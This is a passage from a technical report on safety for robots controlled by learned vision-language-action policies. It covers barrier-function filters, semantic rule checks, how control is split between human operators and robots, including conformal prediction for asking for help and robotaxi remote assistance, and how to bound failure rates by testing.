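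Wilkinson and colleagues protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Depth sensors fill in a three-dimensional map of occupied space, and the software solves Poisson's equation on the free part of the map to get a smooth $h$ that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. The filter enforces the condition at several hundred points on the arm and the held object. With no points on the held object, the share of simulated runs with collisions rose from 8.8% to 23.3%.

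Agarwal extends AEGIS to hazards that move. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and a tracker follows the hazard through the camera image about four times a second. But the filter's condition has no term for the hazard's own speed. In the example above, it would treat the walking person as stationary between updates and allow the robot to approach her at 0.4 m/s when it should be retreating. Agarwal suggests adding such a term. The omission mattered little in the simulations, where hazards moved at 5 centimetres per second, a thirty-second of the walking person's speed.

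Instead of a barrier function, *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a network trained to predict how likely a collision or a dropped object is and how soon it would happen. About once a second, another small network chooses whether to let the VLA continue, save the arm's current position as a safe waypoint, or move the arm back to an earlier one. After the arm moves back, the VLA tries again and may take a different route because it samples its actions at random.

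| Device and policy | Collisions or hazards, without → with | Task success, without → with | Delay | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, π0.5 | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | 0.36 ms per command | Franka arm, two tasks, results only on video |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, π0.5 | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | About 8.5 ms per update of map and filter | Franka arm, with a person and a ball in its way, no rates |
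| Agarwal, π0.5, moving hazards | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | At most 2.2 ms in 99% of steps | SO-101 arm: 11 of 16 → 3 of 16 runs touched the hazard |
| Lou and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | 22.9% → 5.7% | 67.7% → 68.2% | Policy keeps its control rate | Two arms, three tasks, 25 runs each: about 78% fewer hazards |

The collision and success percentages come from simulation, and they can't be used to rank the devices across studies because each study counts harm differently. Agarwal counts a collision when the hazard moves more than a millimetre from where it should be, while the figures from Lou and colleagues cover collisions, stuck arms and uncontrolled motion. Wilkinson and colleagues tested AEGIS and their own filter under the same rules. AEGIS collided in 27.0% of runs, three times as often as their filter, but completed 68.1% of the tasks compared with 55.5%. The two had similar shares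 of runs that succeeded without a collision, at 54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for their filter. A buyer worried about injuries would choose the filter with fewer collisions, but a buyer whose robot sorts plastic toys in a fenced cell might choose AEGIS because it completes more tasks.

The barrier filters are fast enough for variant C, whose VLA sends a command every 20 milliseconds. SafeLoop is too slow to protect the worker, because a hand moving at 0.5 m/s covers half a metre in the second between two of its decisions. It suits problems that develop more slowly, such as an arm gradually wedging itself between the crate and the bin, where returning to a waypoint helps. When Lou and colleagues tested the policy π0, body hazards occurred in 20.8% of runs with no protection, 16.6% when the policy drew a new action from wherever the arm was, and 5.2% when the arm returned to a waypoint.

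There is little physical evidence. Agarwal's 32 runs are the only physical tests of a barrier filter with published counts, and in those runs a person carried the hazard by hand. In Wilkinson and colleagues' demonstration, $h$ stayed positive while a person repeatedly reached into the workspace, which is encouraging but does not show how often the filter would fail.

### Do the limits make robots timid?

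Average success rates in these studies rose or hardly changed with safety filters, despite the common complaint that filters make a robot hesitate and leave its work undone. AEGIS raised success by almost ten percentage points, because an arm that knocks a carton over often loses sight of its target or blocks its own way.

The averages don't show a real drawback, though. The next table splits Agarwal's 1,600 simulated runs around stationary hazards into four outcomes. The right-hand column gives results for the version of the filter that guards the hand, wrist and forearm and doesn't update the hazard's position. The figures for the two outcomes with a collision are calculated by subtraction from the published rates.

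| Outcome | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, no collision | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Task completed, with a collision | 44.9% | 8.7% |
| Task not completed, no collision | 1.5% | 21.9% |
| Task not completed, with a collision | 38.5% | 16.4% |

In more than a fifth of the filtered runs, the robot was timid: it caused no damage but didn't complete the task. Total success still rose slightly with the filter, from 60.0% to 61.6%, while collisions fell from 83.4% to 25.2%. The filter mostly replaced harmful runs with harmless failures and successes without collisions.

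Success rates fell on some tasks. On long, multi-stage tasks, AEGIS reduced success from 54.3% to 46.3% when it could correct both the position and the rotation of the hand. On tasks that varied the target object, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0%. The share of these tasks completed without a collision still rose from 20.8% to 38.2%, so the lost successes were mainly ones in which the robot hit something. Agarwal's physical arm completed 11 of 16 placements with the filter and 13 without it.

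An overly cautious filter is only part of the reason. Hu and colleagues observed that their filter can push the hand to unusual places, such as higher above the table than in most demonstrations. The policy has little training data for these places, so it behaves erratically there. This covariate shift affects all imitation learning, but here the filter causes it. Agarwal notes that the policy can't take a correction into account until it produces its next chunk of actions. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a policy that left its path and kept trying to grasp an object that the filter prevented it from touching. Demonstrations that start from these unusual places might help more than a weaker filter would.

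In SafeLoop's tests, a version that halted whenever the predictor expected a hazard completed almost no tasks, while the version that moved back and tried again succeeded as often as the policy alone. At the returns bench, the robot should therefore back off and try again when a stack of bins is in its way, but the emergency stop should still halt it.

### What each guarantee takes for granted

Hu and colleagues prove that their hand cannot hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both, yet it collided with something in nearly a third of simulated runs. The condition sometimes failed because the vision-language model named the wrong object or the software misjudged its position or size. To remove stray measurements, the software discards the fifth of the points farthest from the centre, which can cut off a real handle or spout. The proof also covers only the hand, so the forearm can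 still hit things.

| Device | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | No command exceeds the cap | The joint sensors and the arm's measurements are right |
| Simplex | The robot can always get back to safety | The robot starts in $S$, the prediction matches its real motion, and a verified fallback exists |
| Barrier filter | $h$ never falls below zero | The obstacle's shape, position and speed are right, the robot follows the corrected command, and a command that meets the condition exists |
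| SafeLoop | Nothing formally | The predictor recognises the hazard, and the way back is clear |

Errors in perception make the limit wrong. If the camera overestimates the distance to a person by 10 centimetres, the filter from the example allows an approach at 0.6 m/s instead of 0.4, and the robot may come within 20 centimetres of the person while logging a distance of 30. The filter calculates $h$ from its own estimate of the scene, so a log in which $h$ stays positive is weak evidence that the robot kept its distance. Anyone assessing the robot should ask for the distance to be measured with separate equipment.

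Better perception wouldn't remove every collision. In the condition where the hazard moved farthest from its starting point, the unfiltered policy collided in 46.0% of Agarwal's runs. The filter reduced this to 30.3% with the hazard's position frozen at the start, 22.4% with tracking, and 18.4% with perfect knowledge of the hazard's shape and motion. The collisions that remained with perfect knowledge must have other causes. For instance, the elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid, and the filter only approximates how the wrist and forearm follow the hand.

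A barrier filter must also exempt the objects the robot may touch, or the arm could never pick anything up. Wilkinson and colleagues delete the target object and its destination from the map of obstacles, using boxes that a detector draws around them. Variant C's programmers would have to be careful with this method, because deleting the whole crate from the map could also delete the worker's hand.

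In AEGIS, the programmer wrote the barrier condition, but a vision-language model decides which object it protects, so the row for limits on motion should list both as holders of the limit. In six of Agarwal's 624 runs in one condition, the model gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object. The programmer alone would hold the limit if the barrier took its distances from variant C's laser scanner and protected everything inside a fixed zone. None of these guarantees refers to the policy's weights, but each still needs a separate argument that it holds for a new policy version.

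### Limits on meaning

A speed cap or minimum distance can't stop a robot from putting a hot pan on a newspaper while still letting it put the pan on a trivet, because the two motions can be the same. At the returns bench, the same problem arises when the robot drops a swollen power bank into a recycling bin full of cardboard. Variant B's programmers can reject the call `place("power bank", "recycling")`, which works as long as the detector recognises power banks. Variant C's planner might output "put the grey box with the others", which no list of forbidden calls would catch.

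One way to limit a learned policy is a robot constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language such as "do not put anything hot on something that burns". A language model reads the rules, a description of the scene and the proposed action, then approves or rejects the action. ASIMOV, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests how well models make such judgements. A model's score is the share of test cases it judges correctly, which helps in choosing between models but does not guarantee that the chosen model will reject every unsafe action.

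Li and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement. The barrier filter corrects each command, and alongside it a slower loop with large models runs about once a second. A vision-language model watches the robot, and a language model translates the instruction into signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. For the pan, such a statement might be

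$$\square\,\big(\text{on}(\text{pan}, \text{paper}) \rightarrow T_{\text{pan}} < 60\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}\big),$$

where $\square$ means "at all times". A program can check this exactly. But a vision model has to say whether the pan is on paper, and a language model wrote the formula, so the program may enforce the wrong rule perfectly. One check a second is also too slow to stop a gripper from opening. The robot would have to pause before it lets go of anything, or the check would have to come before the VLA gets its instruction. Li and colleagues mention lighter devices between the fast and slow loops, among them a "Safety Option Layer" that needs no training.

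Developers can also train safety into the policy. SafeVLA, the best-known attempt, uses constrained reinforcement learning. In its usual form, this method looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays within a budget $b$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \le b.$$

The cost counts unsafe events, and the constraint limits only their average. If the limit $b$ is one unsafe event per 100 tasks, a policy that just meets it may still cause ten in a day of 1,000 returned items. Even that average holds only in situations like those in training. Hu and colleagues object that this makes safety a "soft objective", since nothing checks individual commands while the robot runs. They also point to the resources needed to retrain the policy and collect safe demonstrations.

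Learned limits can still work well. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations of refusal to π0's training, which almost eliminated harmful completions on a real arm. A barrier filter on distances could not have done this. Checking the instruction beforehand was less reliable, since even the better of Cui and colleagues' two planning models missed more than a quarter of the hidden physical dangers. If one item in a hundred in a crate is dangerous, a grader could accept such a model as an additional check, but not as the only safeguard against a power bank ending up in the cardboard.

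Some semantic limits can be enforced as spatial limits. A vision-language model could mark the newspaper as off limits for the pan, and a barrier filter could then filter every command to keep the pan out of the space above it. AEGIS already does this for obstacles that the model identifies. The filter provides a geometric guarantee, but the choice of what to protect still depends on the model. Programmers can take back part of that choice by having the filter protect everything except a short list of permitted surfaces, such as the trivet, though the robot will then avoid some places where the pan could safely go.

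## Deciding what the human operator controls

A safety filter that keeps variant C's arm away from the worker can't determine whether a scratched kettle should go back on sale. Somebody has to choose which decisions go to the operator, when the robot must ask her, and what she can do once it is moving. Engineers have had scales for this division of work since the 1970s, decades before the first VLA.

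### Scales that divide the work between person and machine

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of software agents, traces later scales back to theirs. *Autonomy*, a reference page on human-robot interaction, lists the levels, which are shortened here.

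| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does it all |
| 2 | Offers every option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the human if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the human if it decides to |
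| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers made a scale of robot autonomy in 2014. They split a task into sensing, planning and acting, and their ten levels differ in whether the human, the robot or both do each part. The car industry uses the SAE J3016 standard, which defines six levels of driving automation. At level 2 the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3 the car drives but may prompt the driver to take over, at level 4 it can stop safely on its own within the conditions it was designed for, and at level 5 it needs no driver anywhere.

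Sheridan's levels don't depend on whether the machine's share of the work is programmed or learned. An arm that a person steers by remote control is at level 1, and a welding robot that repeats a written program is at or near level 10. Neither has a learned policy. If the manufacturer replaced the welding program with a VLA, the level would stay the same.

Robot autonomy is commonly defined by how little a human operator does while the robot runs. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 research papers that mention autonomy in the title, abstract or keywords. Only 235 of them defined the term, explicitly or implicitly, and 178 of those used this definition.

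Another 18 papers came closer to addressing control authority. They used what Kim and colleagues call non-deterministic autonomy, the degree to which a robot's behaviour is not specified before it starts. This doesn't separate programmed from learned behaviour either. In Kim and colleagues' example, one robot follows a written list of moves, while another gets only a destination and works out its own route. But a hand-written path planner can also work out a route, and an engineer can read every line of it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure this form of autonomy. They consider counting the "if" statements in the code, but note that the programming would still determine what the robot does in a given situation.

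A grader therefore has to record the operator's share of control separately from the learned policy's, and should do so for each layer. According to *Autonomy*, Miller and Parasuraman found that scales like Sheridan's work best for single subtasks, and that a single level for a whole system is an average across its subtasks. For example, Variant C could be at level 5 for choosing bins, if the operator approves each choice, and at level 8 for moving its arms, because she sees the joint commands only if she opens the log.

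### What one second of reaction time rules out

Variant C's VLA sends 50 commands a second. If the operator needs one second to notice a problem and react, the VLA sends 50 more commands in that time, and a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels half a metre. If the arm then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs another 6 centimetres, so it stops about 56 centimetres from where the problem began. With the speed capped at 0.25 m/s, the total is about 27 centimetres.

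One second is an assumed reaction time. An operator watching for trouble may be faster, and one cutting open a parcel will probably be slower. Even if she reacted in half a second, the uncapped hand would travel 31 centimetres, far enough to reach someone leaning over the crate. The scanner has to prevent the first contact, because her emergency stop can only end a failure that lasts long enough for her to react.

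She can't approve the commands in advance either. A ten-second pick involves 500 commands, and if she spent a second on each, approving them would take more than eight minutes. Approving the VLA's half-second chunks would be quicker because each pick would need only 20 approvals, but the arm would pause after every half-second of movement while she judged 300 joint targets. If she could instead veto each command before it ran, as at Sheridan's level 6, she would have 20 milliseconds to do so.

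The next table applies five user roles to variant C. Feng and colleagues defined the roles for software agents, and the entries for the invented robot are this report's own.

| Role | Choosing tasks and bins | Moving the arms |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Gives every instruction | Drives the arms remotely while the VLA is idle |
| Collaborator | Edits the plan or sorts some items herself | Can take over a moving arm, about a second late |
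| Consultant | Gives her view of an item when the robot asks | Can say "grip it by the handle", which takes effect with the next chunk |
| Approver | Approves the bin for risky items | Impossible for single commands |
| Observer | Reads the log | Can press the emergency stop |

Although the operator can't approve the arms' commands one by one, she can drive the arms remotely, because she then produces the movement herself and doesn't have to judge it. She moves a pair of hand controllers, and software reads their position 50 times a second.

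### Approving, taking over, stopping and driving

If the operator has to approve each plan, the planner shows her a line such as "kettle: repair" before the arm moves. At five seconds a line, 1,000 returned items would take her 83 minutes a day, and she would probably stop reading long before the end. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent meaningless approvals as an open design question for the approver role. The planner could ask only about items that are valuable, dangerous or hard to get back, such as a handbag on its way to recycling. If that is one item in 50, she answers 20 questions in under two minutes and has a reason to look at each.

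A robot that hands over control on request needs a safe way to wait until someone takes it. Driverless-car companies call this a minimal risk condition, and it typically means pulling over. Waiting is easier for Variant C than for a car in traffic, since it can hold still with its gripper closed for as long as necessary. Kim and colleagues distinguish exchanged control, where only one party acts at a time, from simultaneous control, where both act at once. In simultaneous control, for example, the robot might make the movements while the operator sets their speed and direction. Exchanged control is easier to assess because each command in the log comes from only one party. The interface must also show the operator how far the robot had got. Otherwise she may put down a kettle that it was about to turn over and inspect.

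The right to stop the robot at any time requires the least skill from the operator, but it doesn't settle what happens after someone uses the off switch, a question Feng and colleagues raise. At the returns bench, power could come back while the worker's hand is still in the crate. The decision table should therefore have a separate row for restarting, and that right could sensibly go to someone who can see the bench.

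Remote driving gives the operator the most authority but adds a network delay to her reaction time. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach her and her command takes as long to return, a robot hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels another 25 centimetres during the delay. The programmer's limits on speed and space should stay active while she drives, because the worker at the bench is no safer with a tired operator steering the arm than with a learned policy.

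The hardware can permanently remove some of these choices. Funk (2026) reports in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that on 30 July the US road-safety regulator cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in cars without steering wheels, once the company also has state and local approval. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of these cars over two years. The regulator has also proposed a rule that would let robotaxis omit brake pedals. Passengers in a car without these controls cannot take over the driving, so any human help has to come from outside.

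### How a robot can know when to ask

Taking over on request only helps if the robot makes the request. *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017), from MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory, describes a programmed method for deciding when a convoy in a disaster area should ask for its operator. The map is divided into cells, each with an estimated chance that a vehicle will get through. The software multiplies these chances to estimate the chance of completing a route, so a route of ten cells at 99% each has about a 90% chance. The operator sets the risk she accepts for each part of the mission, and the software asks for her when the estimated risk may exceed that limit.

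A language-model planner has no such map. It can assign a confidence score to each option, but it is often confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction. This statistical method turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

The user first chooses a tolerated error rate $\epsilon$, say 15%. Then someone collects a calibration set of $N$ example situations, 400 in their experiments, and labels the correct next step in each. For every example $i$, the program takes the model's confidence $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ in the correct step $y_i$ and computes a score that is high when the model gave the right answer little credit:

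$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}.$$

It sorts the scores and picks the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. With 400 examples and a 15% error rate, this is the 341st. Call it $\hat q$. In a new situation $x$, the language model writes four candidate steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the robot keeps every option whose confidence is high enough:

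$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}.$$

If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the operator to choose, and the operator stops it if the right option is missing.

Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.70 at the returns bench, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.30. For a toaster, the planner gives "repair" 0.82 and everything else less than 0.10, so only "repair" remains and the robot goes ahead. For the scratched kettle, it gives "repair" 0.55 and "restock" 0.35, so both remain and the robot asks the operator.

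The method works even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, because the threshold is based on how the model did on the labelled examples. As long as new situations come from the same mix as the calibration set, the set of options that pass the threshold contains the correct one at least 85% of the time. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter threshold than the one above, so that this guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets that could be drawn. For tasks with several steps, it scores each whole sequence by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step.

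Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on an arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, and on a wheeled robot in an office kitchen. Some kitchen instructions were risky if misread, such as an instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave when one of the two bowls was metal.

| Robot | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
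| Toy food, no help | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | None | 62% | 51% | Never |

The plans met their targets, but the robots often asked for help. A simpler method, which adds options in order of confidence until their total passes a threshold, reached the same share of correct plans and asked in 72% of the food-sorting steps and 81% of the kitchen trials. At KnowNo's kitchen rate, a robot handling 1,000 returned items a day would ask 670 questions. Newer planners would probably ask fewer, since a model that assigns higher confidence to the right answer leaves fewer options in the set. In a comparison without the physical robot, the older model GPT-3.5 still met the 85% target but had to ask in 86% of cases.

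In the kitchen, 87% of plans were right but only 76% of tasks succeeded, because the arm sometimes failed at a step the planner had chosen correctly. Ren and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the step, that the text description of the scene is right, and that the person answers correctly. All three assumptions would be doubtful for variant C, whose VLA moves the arm.

The error rate is also an average over all situations. A robot that meets an 85% target could get every ordinary mug right and make most of its mistakes with power banks. The programmers could calibrate dangerous goods separately with a much lower $\epsilon$, or make the robot ask about them however confident it is.

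*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the idea to motions. The robot draws several candidate actions from its learned policy, and a vision-language model compares their likely outcomes with the instruction. Conformal prediction again filters the candidates, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If the instruction is ambiguous, the robot asks the user. If no candidate would work, it asks for retraining. At the returns bench, the operator can say which grey box she meant, but her answer won't teach the VLA to grasp a wine glass by the stem.

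Deciding when the robot asks a question is a form of control, so it should have its own row in the decision table. Bush and Wang's operator sets the thresholds herself. With KnowNo, a person picks the error rate and labels the examples, but the language model's confidences determine whether the robot asks about a particular kettle.

### Remote helpers for robotaxis and home robots

Driverless-taxi companies have described in some detail how they divide authority between cars and remote staff, in answers to questions from the US Congress. In Waymo's own account, *Advice, not control* (2026), the car requests information when its confidence is low, and it can use or reject the agent's answer. Because the car decides when to send a request and the agents don't watch continuously, an agent may never hear about a mistake the car makes when its confidence is high.

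In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines. Only a US-based team that responds to crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The Swedish trade site etn.se reports in *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* that Waymo has never driven a car remotely outside training.

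Tesla gives its staff more power. They can take direct control as a last resort, at up to ten miles an hour (about 4.5 metres a second), according to the company's letter to Congress, quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. At that speed, with a one-second reaction time and a 300-millisecond delay, the car would travel 5.8 metres before it began to brake.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research indicating that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Markey's staff questioned seven companies, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for their delays. The average one-way delays reported ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Delay matters less when the operator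 gives advice than when the operator steers, and the report found no research on how much delay makes advice dangerous.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Tesla called the number a trade secret. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told reporters that companies withhold it because it would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

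Staffing figures don't show how often Waymo's agents help its cars. If all 70 agents were busy every minute of the week, they would work 11,760 hours, or at most about 106 seconds for each of the 400,000 weekly rides Waymo reports. A typical exchange lasts a few seconds, according to etn.se. At five seconds each, the figures are consistent with anything from almost no help to about 20 exchanges per ride. Even a published count would need to define what counts as help, because the cars usually solve the problem themselves before the agent answers. A grader should ask for separate counts of requests, answers the robot followed, and direct takeovers.

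All the companies told Markey's staff that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. The ability to reject advice protects people only if the car can detect that the advice is bad. At the returns bench, an operator might tell the robot that the crate is clear when the worker has just reached into it, so the operator's answers should pass through the same filter and scanner as the VLA's commands.

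The other failure came during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars got stuck at intersections. Waymo said a sudden rise in requests had overwhelmed its remote staff, Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. One agent is enough for 43 cars if they need help at different times. If all 43 asked at once and each answer took ten seconds, the last car would wait about seven minutes. A warehouse with 40 sorting robots and one remote operator could have the same problem when the lights fail or a new type of packaging arrives.

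The division of control in a home robot can change from one chore to the next. When the robotics company 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it offered owners scheduled sessions in which an employee would remotely guide the robot through chores it didn't yet know. The employee controls the robot's motion during a session, and the learned policy controls it again afterwards. NEO therefore needs two decision tables, and a buyer should ask 1X what share of the robot's working hours falls under each. For a humanoid on trial in a factory, the equivalent question is how many times per shift a person pauses, resets or drives it, and who keeps that count.

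### Corrections that retrain the policy

An operator who takes over also leaves a recording of what the robot should have done. In a common variant of the DAgger training method, the operator watches the robot work and takes control only when she sees a mistake. The developers add her actions to the training data $D_k$ and train the policy again:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{(x_t, u_t) : \text{operator in control at time } t\}.$$

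These examples help against covariate shift because they begin where the policy goes wrong, but they are few. If the operator corrects 20 picks a day for three seconds each, she produces 3,000 examples, while 1,000 picks contain 500,000 commands. Developers can give the corrections extra weight in training so that the policy's own commands don't outweigh them.

Physical Intelligence used corrections of this kind to train π\*0.6. Experts took over remotely during the robot's attempts. The training treated the experts' actions as good, while a second network evaluated the robot's own actions. A single expert's correction, like the preferences in the reward, may have passed into π0.7 through the recordings.

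The operator's reaction time also affects the recordings. If she takes over a second late, the 50 commands before her correction caused the trouble. Developers who keep the whole episode because it ended well would train the policy to repeat those commands, so they should cut or label that second. She can also correct only what she sees and has time to react to. If the scanner always cuts the power first, the data will contain no example of the arm turning away from the worker, and the policy may keep approaching the worker.

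Operators may also make different decisions. If one restocks scratched kettles and another sends them to repair, a policy trained on both has no consistent rule to learn. KnowNo's calibration has a similar weakness, because its guarantee no longer holds once the goods or the person's preferences change. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) addresses this with a version of conformal prediction that adjusts its threshold during use, even when the expert gives feedback only occasionally.

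The decision table should list the operators by name in the "shaped by" column, alongside the demonstrators and the programmers. A night-shift operator with no authority over the arm's path may still change it between Monday and Friday, so that kettles go to repair without anyone having decided that they should.

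## Testing a policy whose actions cannot be listed

An engineer can review every call that variant B's planner can make and confirm that none is forbidden. Variant C's VLA can produce far too many movements to review this way, so she has to run the robot in a sample of situations and count the failures. The count gives her only an upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on how often the policy fails in situations like the ones she sampled.

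### What a run without failures shows

Suppose variant C makes 100 test picks and its arm never crosses into the worker's side of the bench. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the policy fails in a share $p$ of picks, and the picks are independent, the chance of $n$ picks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

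$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 1,000 items a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 30 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1 |

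A single failure in the 100 picks would raise the limit from 2.95% to 4.7%.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) applies a slightly tighter bound from the same family to a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. The policy ran 50 times in each of two scenes that differed from its training scenes. With new objects on the table, none of them red, it succeeded 38 times, so its true success rate is at least 64.1% with 95% confidence. With a second red object in view, it succeeded four times, which gives a lower limit of 3.5%. A user who needs a 60% success rate could accept the policy for the first scene but not for the second.

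Each limit applies only to the conditions under which the policy was tested, and those can change without anyone noticing. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that folded shirts in 13 of 20 trials. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, the same policy failed all eight trials from the same starting positions. If its success rate were still 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would be less than 1 in 4,000.

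The formula also assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, the robot does one job after another without a reset, so each job starts in the state the last one left. The analysis must treat the whole run as one observation or account for the dependence in some other way. At the returns bench, a kettle left leaning out of a bin can spoil the next ten placements. If 300 successful picks come from ten crates, and the picks from each crate succeed or fail together, the real sample size is 10 and the limit rises from 1% to 26%.

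Claims about unfamiliar objects have a similar problem. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their training, points out that such claims depend on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. If an engineer tries 15 new products 20 times each and sees no failures in 300 trials, up to 18% of new products could still give the robot trouble.

### Why machine safety asks for so much more

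ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades safety functions from performance level a to e. Level d requires a rate of dangerous failures below $10^{-6}$ per hour, or less than one in a million hours. For a constant failure rate $\lambda$, the chance of $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$T \approx \frac{3}{\lambda} = 3 \text{ million hours}.$$

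To show that it meets level d, one robot would have to run for 342 years without a dangerous failure, or 1,000 robots would have to run day and night for 125 days without one. A test of 300 ten-second picks lasts 50 minutes. If all the picks are clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.6 per hour, which is 3.6 million times the maximum for level d.

The comparison is unfair to the policy in some ways. A performance level applies to a safety function, such as the scanner's power cut, and a dropped kettle is usually not a failure of that function. Manufacturers calculate the level from failure data for the parts, redundancy and how many of its own faults the system detects, rather than demonstrating it by running machines for centuries. They also follow design rules meant to prevent systematic errors.

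Testers can also save time by staging the dangerous situation. If somebody comes close to the robot ten times an hour, one dangerous failure in a million hours means one missed person in ten million approaches. Thirty million approaches without a miss would demonstrate this rate. Staging one every ten seconds would take about 83,000 hours instead of 3 million. That is still nine and a half years for one robot, and the staged approaches would have to resemble real ones.

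The arithmetic matters most when a learned model performs the safety function, like the planner that halts a humanoid when a person is nearby. Manufacturers can measure how fast a relay wears out, and a second relay can take over when the first fails. A neural network fails on particular inputs instead of wearing out, and an identical copy receiving the same camera images fails on them too. So most of the evidence for its safety has to come from testing, and updating the weights can make that evidence obsolete. Variant C's scanner rule avoids this problem because it doesn't use the network.

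### Setting up a test

The tester first writes down the operating conditions. For variant C, they might include the kinds of goods, how full the crate is, the lighting, and whether the worker is absent, standing at the bench or reaching into the crate. She then draws test situations from these conditions at random, ideally in the proportions found in the warehouse's records. If she chose the situations herself, she would probably miss some that matter. When Vincent and colleagues changed colours in a simulator, one policy performed much worse with a lime-green can on a beige floor, but a blue cube made little difference to another policy.

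Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate but includes few rare cases. If one returned item in 100 is dangerous, 300 random picks will include about three dangerous items. Even if the robot handles all three without a failure, its failure rate on such items could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Dangerous items such as power banks, knives and leaking bottles therefore need their own series of trials and their own limit.

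The next step is to define success. Three members of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them called it a failure and one a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that whoever designed the behaviour write detailed criteria in advance, and that somebody else score the trials. The scorer shouldn't be a demonstrator either, because demonstrators know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds.

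The scorer also shouldn't know which policy is running. Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, did this in 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 trials for each combination of task, policy and condition. For each bundle of trials, an evaluator arranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the live camera image, then ran every policy once in random order, resetting the scene to the same arrangement between runs. Any change in the light during the afternoon therefore affected all the policies about equally.

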